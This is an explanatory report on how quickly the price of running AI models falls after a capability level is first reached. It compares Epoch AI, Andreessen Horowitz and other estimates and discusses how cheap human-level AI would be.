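# How Quickly Inference Costs Fall After an AI System First Reaches a Capability Level

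## The question and the argument it comes from

Inference means running a trained AI model to get output, such as an answer, a translation or computer code. It takes time on expensive chips, and the first system to reach a given level of ability often costs a lot to run. Later systems reach the same level for much less. Published estimates of how fast the cost falls range from under 2x to 900x a year.

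The most important capability level is the ability to do a human worker's job. Suppose that the first AI system to reach it costs far more to run than the worker earns. How quickly that cost falls would affect how much time a society has between the first demonstration of such a system and its spread through the economy. It also bears on an older dispute about whether human-level AI would arrive gradually or suddenly.

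### Running a model and paying for it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, describes the main stages of developing a model. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays this once, but every request adds a further cost for inference.

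The more tasks a model performs, the less its training adds to the cost of each one. A training bill of $500 million comes to 50 cents a task over a billion tasks and half a cent over a hundred billion. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a formal model of when organisations replace staff with AI, expresses this as a limit in which the training cost per deployment goes to zero as deployments multiply, leaving only the operating cost. It also assumes that the operating cost does not depend on how capable the system is. That assumption is hard to accept, because reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, get better results on hard problems by using more computation each time.

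Providers bill for text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and they usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. On 23 September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed a peak price for its V4 Pro model of $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) used these rates to estimate the cost of its experiments. At these rates, a task in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 would cost 46 cents. If a reasoning model wrote 500,000 tokens to reach the same answer, the task would cost $2.24 at the same price per token. If the model succeeded only half the time, the buyer would pay about $4.50 for each success. The price per token and the price per completed task can therefore move differently, and an employer needs the price per completed task to judge whether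 the machine is cheaper than a person.

To measure how much cheaper a given level of ability has become, researchers mostly define the level as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks used to score every model. They record the price of the first model to reach that score, then find the cheapest model that reaches it at each later date. Reaching a benchmark score is very different from doing a job, but the benchmark stays the same as models change.

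The price a buyer pays also differs from the provider's cost of serving the request, and the difference is the provider's margin. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) points out that providers charge substantially different prices for the same Qwen3 models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. These differences partly reflect how long a text each provider lets the model handle, and partly region, traffic and competition. Prices can also fall without any change in the technology. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* finds an uneven stretch in the price trend around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open-weight models, whose parameters are public, may have pushed down what the makers of closed models could charge. Nearly all the public evidence concerns prices, since providers seldom publish their costs.

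### AI Impacts and "starting high"

The worry about a sudden jump in AI progress is older than today's price lists. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts, a research project on the likely consequences of human-level AI, in 2014. In February 2018 the project published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the reasons to expect sudden progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that people had argued for years over whether advanced AI would let some small group, or the AI systems themselves, take over the world. Few had changed their minds, and much of the evidence was in private conversations, so she wanted to write it down. She added that she did not find the arguments she had collected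 very compelling so far, and that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

The review defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would suggest, and it measures the size of a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. Its example is a 2007 jump in the playing strength of chess computers, which equalled a little over five years of progress at the previous rate. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five across all of technology and knew of several other likely cases. This rarity matters because some of the most alarming scenarios, such as one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, arguably need a large jump somewhere. The review considers eleven arguments that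 AGI might be an exception to this pattern.

One of these arguments, "starting high", begins from a kind of jump that the count deliberately excludes. Any measure that was at zero makes an infinitely large jump when it first leaves zero, which is true but uninteresting for a measure like "number of AGI systems". But a new technology may also introduce other measures, and some of these may start far above zero. The first airplane was already 40 feet wide, though it did not fly far, fast or high, and no series of tiny flying machines had led up to that width. The argument is that if wingspan can start at a high value, perhaps a measure with real social consequences can too, and a first human-level AI would be a likely place for this to happen. AI Impacts concluded that no technology is likely to start high on an interesting measure, and that AGI does not seem especially likely to be the exception.

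### Where running cost comes in

The review's passage on starting high does not discuss what the first system would cost to run, but another of its eleven arguments, "Train vs. test", comes close. It rests on the assumptions that searching for a design takes much more computation than training a system, and that training takes much more than running it. By the time anyone succeeded, there would therefore be enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts rejected the conclusion that this would produce a jump, because the copies would only replace slightly worse software. That objection did not depend on how much computation it takes to run a system.

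That premise matters because a system's cost affects how widely it is used. If a job pays $50 an hour, a system that does it equally well for a hundred times the wage costs $5,000 an hour. An employer would use it only where no suitable person is available or where speed is worth almost any price. At a hundredth of the wage, the system costs 50 cents an hour, and nearly everyone who employs people in that job has a reason to try it. The cheaper system is no more capable, but it would take on more of the world's work in its first year and so start higher on any measure of social effect.

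Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), written when reasoning models were new, argues that the first human-level AI systems may initially cost more to run than the people they could replace. This could happen if developers reach that level by using ever more computation per task, because each tenfold increase in computation may raise the running cost by up to ten times. Earlier trends suggested instead that the first such systems might cost much less than human labour, so their owners could deploy them at once for a large profit and spend it on more chips and more copies. An initial period of high costs would let safety researchers study the systems, and world leaders see what they do, before the economy changed much. How long that period lasted would depend on how fast the price fell.

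In this argument, "human-level" must refer to ability alone, but some well-known definitions also require low cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), described its definition as more demanding than its predecessor's, which required only a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Under the newer definition, an AI that could do every task but cost ten times a human worker's wage would not yet count. The combined forecast of the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That date is for a machine that is already cheaper than human workers.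 A more expensive version could come earlier, and the forecast doesn't show how much earlier.

### Annual factors and halving times

Authors state falling prices in two ways. Some give an annual factor, the number of times cheaper something becomes in a year, so that 10x means a tenth of the price a year later. Others give the time in which the price halves. If the price falls at a steady rate, it stands after *t* months at the starting price divided by the annual factor raised to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to half the starting price and solving for *t* gives

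halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual factor | Price after one year of a task that cost $100 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | $50 | 12 months |
| 5x | $20 | 5.2 months |
| 10x | $10 | 3.6 months |
| 50x | $2 | 2.1 months |

Conversely, a halving time of h months means that the price falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so a price that halves every two months falls 64x in a year. When halving times are short, small differences between them have a large effect on the annual factor. Shortening the halving time from 3.6 months to 2.1 months raises the annual factor from about 10x to about 50x. An annual factor may also be extrapolated from less than a year of data. For example, converting a threefold fall over six months to 9x a year assumes that the price will fall threefold again in the next six months.

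Converting between halving times and yearly rates makes published claims easier to compare. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that prices halve in 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or about 1.9x and 1.6x a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives a range of 9x to 900x a year, which *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) restates as halving times of 3.8 down to 1.2 months. A system that starts at a hundred times the wage would match it after two years if its cost fell 10x a year, but would take more than six and a half years at 2x.

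### Three different quantities

Such figures differ partly because they measure different things. A price tier is a class of product, and economy models improve from year to year, so the price of that tier may fall slowly while the price of any fixed level of ability falls fast. People discussing whether AI is getting cheaper tend to confuse three quantities: the price of a fixed level of ability, the highest level any system has reached, and buyers' total spending.

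Epoch AI's data show that the price of a given capability level can fall while the price of the best model rises. In November 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, at $20 per million tokens. By mid-March 2023, a slightly better score was available for $2. That same month, GPT-4 raised the top score to 86%, at $37.50. The old level had become ten times cheaper, while the best available model cost nearly twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds this pattern more widely. Much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, even as the price of any given score fell remarkably fast. For human-level AI, progress at the frontier determines when the first system arrives, and the fall in price at a fixed level determines how long it stays expensive.

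Total spending is price times quantity, so it can rise while every price falls. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that token use will grow 24-fold, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month, by 2030. If the average price per token fell tenfold over the same period, buyers would still spend 2.4 times as much as they do now. If it fell a hundredfold, they would spend about a quarter as much. A company whose AI bill doubles can therefore tell very little from the increase about whether a given piece of work has become cheaper. It may be buying far more of the same work, or using a newer, more expensive model for work the old one could not do.

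## The price per token at a fixed benchmark score

The range of 9x to 900x a year comes from Epoch AI's 2025 study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind today's chatbots.) The study tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that can reach a given score. Later studies often use its figures for comparison, and much of the spread in those figures comes from how Epoch constructed them.

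### Finding the cheapest model that qualifies

Epoch's method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it that was once the record. Each time a new model beat all its predecessors, its score became a level to track.
2. List the models that match or beat that score, in order of release. If a provider later cuts a model's price, enter the model again at the new price and date.
3. Go down the list and keep an entry only if it is cheaper than every qualifying entry before it.
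4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining prices against their dates.

The third step leaves a series of prices that can only go down. The fourth turns it into a single rate. A straight line in the logarithm of price means that the price falls by the same percentage in every period:

ln P(t) = a − bt

where P(t) is the price after t years, a is the logarithm of the starting price on the line, and b is its slope. The annual factor is then e^b, so a slope of 3.7 gives about 40x a year. Epoch preferred this form because it fitted the data much better than a straight line through the prices themselves. It reported a rate only where at least four prices remained after the third step.

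The six benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge, GPQA Diamond for PhD-level science, MATH-500 and the hardest level of the MATH test for mathematics, HumanEval for coding, and Chatbot Arena, in which people compare the answers of two chatbots. The final lines use 36 different prices. Most came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and nine came from Epoch's own records of older models. Epoch used the developer's price if the developer sold access to the model, and otherwise used the median price across the companies offering it.

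Providers charge different rates for input and output tokens, so Epoch combined them into a single price for each model, counting three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its release, so its combined price was (3 × $30 + $60) / 4, or $37.50 per million tokens. Epoch left out reasoning models because they generate so many more tokens that their price per token is a misleading measure of what an answer costs.

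### GPT-4's level on science questions

Epoch's example is GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Six prices remain after the third step.

| Release date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
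| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to compare the first price with the last. The price fell about 312-fold in 21 months, or roughly 26x a year. The fitted line gives about 40x a year. It is steeper because prices stayed high until February 2024 and were very low from March, so the line starts well above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

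Nearly all of the fall in price after GPT-4 Turbo came from three new models in one spring, so an annual rate, which suggests a steady decline, describes it poorly. Between 26 February and 10 May 2024 the price dropped 46-fold, from $6 to $0.13, and over the following seven months it fell by one cent. Comparing the first and latest prices gives a fall of about 7x a year as of late February, about 130x as of 10 May, and 26x as of December.

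### Why the rates run from 9x to 900x

Epoch's table contains 21 lines of this kind, each with between four and nine prices. Their median rate of decline is 50x a year. All 21 end between $0.07 and $0.18 per million tokens, whichever benchmark and level they follow. They start at $2 to $60 and cover periods from seven months to almost three years. The rate for each level therefore depends mainly on how expensive the first model was and how soon one of the very cheap models reached the same level.

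The slowest and fastest rates differ mainly because the price falls took different lengths of time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU first cost $2, and 19 months later it cost $0.07. That 29-fold fall gives a rate of about 9x a year. GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond first cost $7.50, and seven months later it cost $0.12. That 62-fold fall is only about twice as large, but it happened so much faster that the fitted line gives a rate of about 900x a year, although no price in the study fell 900-fold within a year.

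The 900x figure also depends heavily on one model's score. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, and the last of the four prices on its line is for Phi 4, which scored exactly 53%. Epoch's scores on this test have a standard error of around three percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored 52%, it would not have qualified, and the next two models on the line would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. Refitting the line to those prices gives about 150x a year. One correct answer more or less can therefore change the top of the published range by a factor of six.

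Phi 4 is also the last model on nine of the 21 lines. The lines share many of their prices in this way, so they are far from independent. If Phi 4's price or scores were unusual, much of the table would be too.

When Epoch repeated its fits without prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. Rates rose overall even for levels that models had first reached before 2024, which Epoch took as a sign that prices had recently begun to fall faster. But fits to shorter periods are more erratic. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the same restriction lowers the rate to about 25x a year, because the four remaining prices include the long flat stretch after May. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk that presents these findings, Cottier (2025)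 repeated that doubt about the rate but was fairly confident that any new capability would quickly become much cheaper to use.

### The same model on different benchmarks

How quickly "GPT-4 level" performance became cheaper depends on the benchmark. Epoch's fitted prices imply that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by about 16x a year on MMLU, 37x on HumanEval, 40x on GPQA Diamond and 75x on Chatbot Arena, even though the starting model and its price are the same in all four cases.

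The reason is that cheap models matched GPT-4 on some tests long before others. On 10 May 2024, a buyer could match GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score for $0.13 per million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Flash. But that model scored only 79% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on MMLU was still GPT-4 Turbo, at $15 per million tokens, more than a hundred times as much. No model under a dollar matched GPT-4 on MMLU until Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025.

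A buyer who needed a model as good as GPT-4 on all of these tests would have had to wait for the price to fall on the test where it fell most slowly, because the cheapest model that passes all the tests can't cost less than the cheapest model that passes any one of them. Most jobs require many abilities, so the slower lines are probably a better guide to how fast a system that can do a whole job would become cheap, though they cover only what the benchmarks test.

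### An earlier estimate of 10x a year

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz measured prices this way before Epoch did, in *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published in November 2024. Its estimate, which became popular in the industry as "LLMflation", tracked the cheapest model in each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached it at $0.06 per million tokens, so the price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or 10x a year.

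GPT-4 was the first model to score 83, in March 2023, and the price of models at that level had since fallen about 62-fold, or roughly 12x a year. Appenzeller considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and used a simple average of input and output prices. He warned that developers could have trained models on the test questions, accidentally or deliberately, and that he might have missed cheaper models. Epoch made different choices, but its line for GPT-3's level on MMLU gives nearly the same rate, about 12x a year.

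Another well-known figure is a fall of more than 280-fold in the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* attributes the figure to Stanford University's *AI Index 2025*. Epoch's table has the same two prices for GPT-3.5's level on MMLU. Over 22 months, that is a fall of about 21x a year. Epoch's fitted line is shallower, at about 16x a year, whereas on GPQA Diamond it was steeper than the comparison of first and last prices.

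### Why price tiers fall more slowly

The much lower rates of under 2x a year come from Du, who estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Du sorts models by market position and price. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models between $0.50 and $5, and flagship models more than $5. Du then fits an exponential curve to the prices within each tier to calculate the halving time.

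Models in each tier become more capable over the years, and defining the tiers by price also hides some of the largest price falls. When the price of a given level of ability falls from $10 to $0.30, that level moves from the flagship tier to the economy tier, but prices within each tier may change little.

The curves also fit the prices loosely. The economy curve uses 23 prices and explains 19% of their variation, while the mid-tier curve uses 25 and explains 31%. The flagship curve explains only 3%, and Du concludes that flagship prices do not follow a steady decline. The boundaries between tiers are not always clear. Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship model but also uses its $30 input price as the start of a typical mid-tier path that runs through GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 at $2.

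Du's paper also tries to hold quality fixed, and estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell 99.3% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. That is about 140-fold in less than three years, or around 6x a year, which is about three times the annual factor for the economy tier. The exact number deserves little weight because the quality score is a rough composite of benchmark results. Epoch's median of 50x a year is still about eight times as high, so holding quality fixed explains only part of the gap between Du's headline rates and Epoch's. Even so, an employer who used the tier rates to predict when a human-level system would become affordable would expect much too long a wait.

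### What could make the rates too high

Epoch's method assumes that two models with the same score are equally capable. But a score can overstate a model's ability if its developers accidentally train on the test questions or use what they know about the benchmark to decide how to train. Epoch says the second practice seems to have become more common since 2024, the same period in which it found the fastest price falls. A small, cheap model tuned to a benchmark could match an older model's score but be less useful, in which case the measured price fall would be larger than the fall in what buyers pay for equally useful models.

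The size of this effect in Epoch's lines is unknown, but it can be large elsewhere. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a different kind of price index. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the index's yearly movement by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6 a year. A benchmark can therefore be adequate for ranking models but poor for measuring how fast prices fall.

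The choice of levels also favours steep declines, because each line starts with a model that had just set a record, and such models tend to be expensive. GPT-4's price in March 2023 reflected everything it could do and how few models came close to it, so its level on a single test was bound to look expensive next to later models designed to be cheap. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception. It set its MMLU record at only $2, eight days before GPT-4 appeared, and its line shows one of the two slowest declines in the table.

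This bias matters less for human-level AI, though, than it would for a general index of AI prices. The first system able to do a human job would also set a new record, and would quite possibly be expensive. A method that starts from the first model to reach each level is therefore roughly the right way to estimate how fast that system's price would fall. The resulting rate could mislead if applied to a system that was cheap from the beginning, or to one that has already had its first large price falls.

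Two of Epoch's rules, like the choice of levels, tend to make the estimated price declines steeper. The method keeps only new low prices, so every line ends on a price cut, and any later months without a cut don't affect the slope. The price of GPT-3.5's level on MMLU reached $0.07 in October 2024 and was no lower when Epoch's data ended the following February, but its line stops in October. Epoch also requires at least four prices per line, which excludes levels that had seen only one or two price cuts. Some of those levels may have been too new to have a longer record, but any that stayed expensive would be excluded too.

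With so few points, the type of regression can matter a lot. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* applies a similar method to the cost of completing tasks, and reports three fits to the same results from Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark. An ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and the prices as uncertain, gives a halving time of 2.43 months, or a fall of about 31x a year. Treating the prices as exact and the dates as uncertain gives 1.03 months, or about 3,200x a year. A fit that allows for error in both gives 1.41 months, or about 365x a year. The three fits would give nearly the same answer if the points lay close to a straight line.

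*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* found much smaller price falls for models with open licences than for all models together, and the rates for open models varied less between levels of quality. Any company can offer an open model, so competition should already keep its price near the cost of running it. Some of the fastest falls in Epoch's table may therefore reflect sellers of closed models giving up high margins, which they can do only once. Epoch considered this possibility and found no clear evidence for it.

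### Models that write more tokens

To check whether newer models needed more tokens to reach the same score, Epoch estimated the full cost of running a benchmark from its own records of how many tokens each model processed. For the six levels it examined, this cost fell at a similar rate to the price per token. The largest difference was for the level that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on GPQA Diamond in June 2024, where the evaluation cost fell 200x a year and the price per token fell 400x. These rates correspond to similar halving times of about 1.6 and 1.4 months.

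The check makes it unlikely that Epoch's results for ordinary models are an artefact of counting tokens. It does not settle the matter for reasoning models, which the price lines leave out. This omission was easier to accept when the data ended in February 2025, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, only a few months earlier. Appenzeller noted at the time that o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, as much as GPT-3 had at launch. Reasoning models have since become central to progress at the frontier, so the first system to do a human job would very probably be one. Epoch's per-token lines do not show how fast such a system becomes cheaper.

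Epoch returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which measured the cost of reaching a score instead of the price per token, included reasoning models, and found that the cost had fallen 13x a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues had estimated that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5x to 10x a year. Both results are well below the earlier median of 50x. At 50x a year, a system that cost a hundred times a worker's wage would match the wage in about 14 months. At 13x it would take 22 months, and at 5x nearly three years.

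## The price per completed task

With reasoning models, the price per token can fall while each answer gets more expensive. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens for an older model that writes 2,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs 2 cents. If it charges $2 per million for a newer reasoning model that writes 30,000 tokens per answer, each answer costs 6 cents, three times as much.

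Cottier notes that the extra tokens usually improve accuracy. If the older model is right 20% of the time and the newer one 90%, a correct answer costs 10 cents from the older model and just under 7 cents, or a third less, from the newer one.

### The expected price of a success

That last calculation divides the price of an attempt by the success rate. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. The buyer pays c for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, ends up back at the start. The expected price of a success, V, therefore satisfies V = c + (1 − p)V, which gives

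V = c / p

This formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Benchmark averages can hide cases where this is false. A model that scores 50% may solve half of the tasks on every attempt and never solve the other half, however many times it tries.

The formula also assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free. If checking an attempt costs k, the price per success is (c + k) / p. If each check costs $1, the older model in the example costs $5.10 per success and the newer one about $1.18. Nearly all of that difference comes from the success rate, because inference is now a small part of the total cost and cheaper tokens would barely reduce it.

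Most studies of falling prices compare models at the same score. If two models both score 60%, the ratio of their prices per attempt is also the ratio of their prices per success. This ratio doesn't include the cost of checking the results.

The main measure in *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) is the price per success. Gundlach and colleagues cite two of the paper's estimates, in which this price fell 24.5x a year on MATH-500 and 3.23x a year on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics test drawn from a competition for American high-school students. These rates are equivalent to the price halving every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every seven months on AIME. Since both tests are in mathematics and the measure is the same, something other than the subject or the unit of price must explain the gap.

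### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it would cost to run entire benchmarks on many models. They took the token counts that Epoch AI recorded when it tested each model and multiplied them by the lowest price any provider was charging. The prices come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages and run from April 2024 to November 2025.

Whenever a model's price changed, they entered it again at the new price. That gave them 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Their third benchmark was a set of mock AIME exams. They left out free offers. They also left out price increases, which mostly happened when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. Leaving out the increases makes sense for their purpose, but it can only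 make the measured fall steeper.

For each benchmark they fitted an equation of this form:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

Here t is the date in years, and logit(score) means ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at any given time, and β₂ measures how the log price of a fixed score changes each year. The annual factor is e^(−β₂). In its 2025 study, Epoch drew a separate line for each score, through four to nine prices. The pooled equation uses far more data but assumes that every score gets cheaper at the same rate.

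The main results cover models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Annual factor, frontier models | 90% confidence interval | Prices used | Annual factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 | 3.8x |
| AIME (mock papers) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 13 | 1.6x |

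The summary figure of 5x to 10x a year comes from the frontier results. Prices fell more slowly across all models, perhaps because many developers aim for speed or for abilities that these benchmarks don't test.

The SWE-bench result is very uncertain. An annual factor of 0.7x would mean that the price of a fixed score rose by almost half each year, and 13 prices are too few to rule that out. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with no progress on this benchmark. This is a serious gap in the evidence because fixing software bugs is much closer to paid work than answering exam questions is.

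### New levels get cheaper faster than old ones

A single rate of decline does not fit every score well. When Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond into bands of scores and tracked the cheapest models in each, the price fell 1.7x a year in the lowest band and 31x a year in the highest. No steady rate fitted the band from 40% to 60%, where the price dropped suddenly, probably because of competition between sellers.

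The figure for the highest band may be based on very few models. In the discussion of *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, an earlier analysis, Gundlach said that only two models fell in the band above 70% when he tried the method on GPQA Diamond.

High scores are harder to reach, and they were also reached more recently. GPT-4 had reached the low scores on GPQA Diamond more than a year before these prices begin, whereas the record in May 2024 was still only 53%. The lowest band may have become cheap before the study started, while prices for the highest band first fell during it.

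Epoch AI's 2026 study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, supports the explanation based on age. It tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, mock AIME exams, the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, chess puzzles, and puzzles about an unfamiliar game. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, the average cost of a level falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later.

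Those quarterly falls are equivalent to about 75x and 4.7x a year. If the rate slows evenly between the two, the cost falls about 37x in the first year and 9x in the second. The study's headline average of 13x a year therefore understates how fast the cost falls soon after a capability level is first reached and overstates how fast it falls later. The slowdown appears on only three of the five benchmarks.

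The study suggests that the first company to reach a capability level can charge extra until competitors arrive. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that, if so, the cost of producing the answers may be falling more slowly than the price. Pplware adds that the study does not test this explanation.

In one of the study's examples, the price fell much faster than the study's average. OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question. The price had fallen 725-fold, a rate of at least 80-fold per year.

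How fast costs fall also depends on the subject, though less strongly. Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on the puzzles, or roughly 7x to 9x a year, and 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics, or roughly 16x to 19x a year.

For comparison, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the price of computing fell 1.51x a year between 1940 and 2001, and that the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84x a year between 2001 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the AI line in this comparison is an extrapolation before 2023. Even so, the 4.7x yearly fall for a two-year-old capability level is much faster than either, while the 1.7x yearly fall in the lowest GPQA Diamond band is between the two.

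Emberson and Roodman warn that the rate cannot be exact, because the data cover three years and can reasonably be averaged in several ways. Their method also assumes that a buyer always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. A company that switches once a year would pay old prices for much of that year.

### Coding tasks

Some of the fastest estimated declines in price per task come from coding. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, in which a model writes a program and revises it after feedback, with five attempts in all. An analysis of its results tracks the cost of reaching each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points. For each month from July 2023 to August 2025, it divides the cost of using the cheapest model that had reached a score by the cost when a model first reached that score.

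A line fitted through all of these series shows the price halving about every two months, or falling 65x a year. The choice of regression changes the result, as it did for Aider Polyglot, but the effect is smaller here. An ordinary regression on WeirdML gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or 33x a year, and treating the dates as uncertain instead of the prices gives 1.67 months, or 146x a year. Reaching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents a task with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and about 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, which is roughly 430 times less.

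The analysis uses prices from the summer of 2025, even for models released long before then. This makes little difference for closed models, since their makers usually cut prices by releasing a new model and leave the old model's price unchanged. Providers of open models do cut prices over time, but those models affect the results mainly from 2025 onwards.

The order in which models appeared matters more. OpenAI released o1-preview and the much cheaper o1-mini on the same day. If o1-preview had come out one day earlier, the series for a score of 35% would have begun with a huge price drop. Sampling once a month reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Like Epoch's lines, the series share many models, so they are far from independent.

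Each series also starts when a model first reaches a score, so the method gives a lot of weight to the early period, when prices tend to fall fastest. The Aider Polyglot results, from 225 programming exercises in six languages, cover only about one year.

### The bill for the best model

For someone who always uses the best available model, costs have risen instead. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year. These rates are rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark during the period, but the cost rose on all three.

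Both trends can hold at once. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but the next improvement in the score needs a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The average cost of running a benchmark, taken over all the models tested, rose for GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly level for SWE-bench Verified, though some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

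Part of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond therefore comes from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, frontier models' scores improved only about half as fast. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software, where record scores rose 14% and 12% faster than cost-adjusted ones. The GPQA Diamond result also depends on the sample. Among only the seven models that had set records, adjusting for cost did not change the trend, though seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and time.

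The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that improving AI by using more inference adds a lasting cost to every use, and has examined how the cost of running models rises as they become able to complete longer tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that every model in that comparison was the best available at its release. The comparison therefore shows what an ability costs when it first becomes available, but not what the same ability costs a year later.

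### Price indices for the whole market

The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score is a small part of what companies sell. A statistical agency that measures inflation wants the average price change across the market. Zhu compares two ways to calculate that average for AI.

A matched-model index tracks each product's price from month to month and averages the changes. Suppose a provider sells a model at $3 per million tokens all year and in June adds a far more capable model, also at $3. Neither price changes, so the index stays flat, even though $3 now buys the better model.

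A hedonic index corrects for quality by estimating how much of a product's price its characteristics explain. Economists developed the approach for goods such as computers, where speed and memory improve quickly. Zhu uses a single measure of capability, estimated from scores on 64 benchmarks, in the equation

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δₜ + error

β measures how much price rises with capability, and δₜ measures how high prices are in month t for any given capability. The change in δₜ between two months is the quality-adjusted price change.

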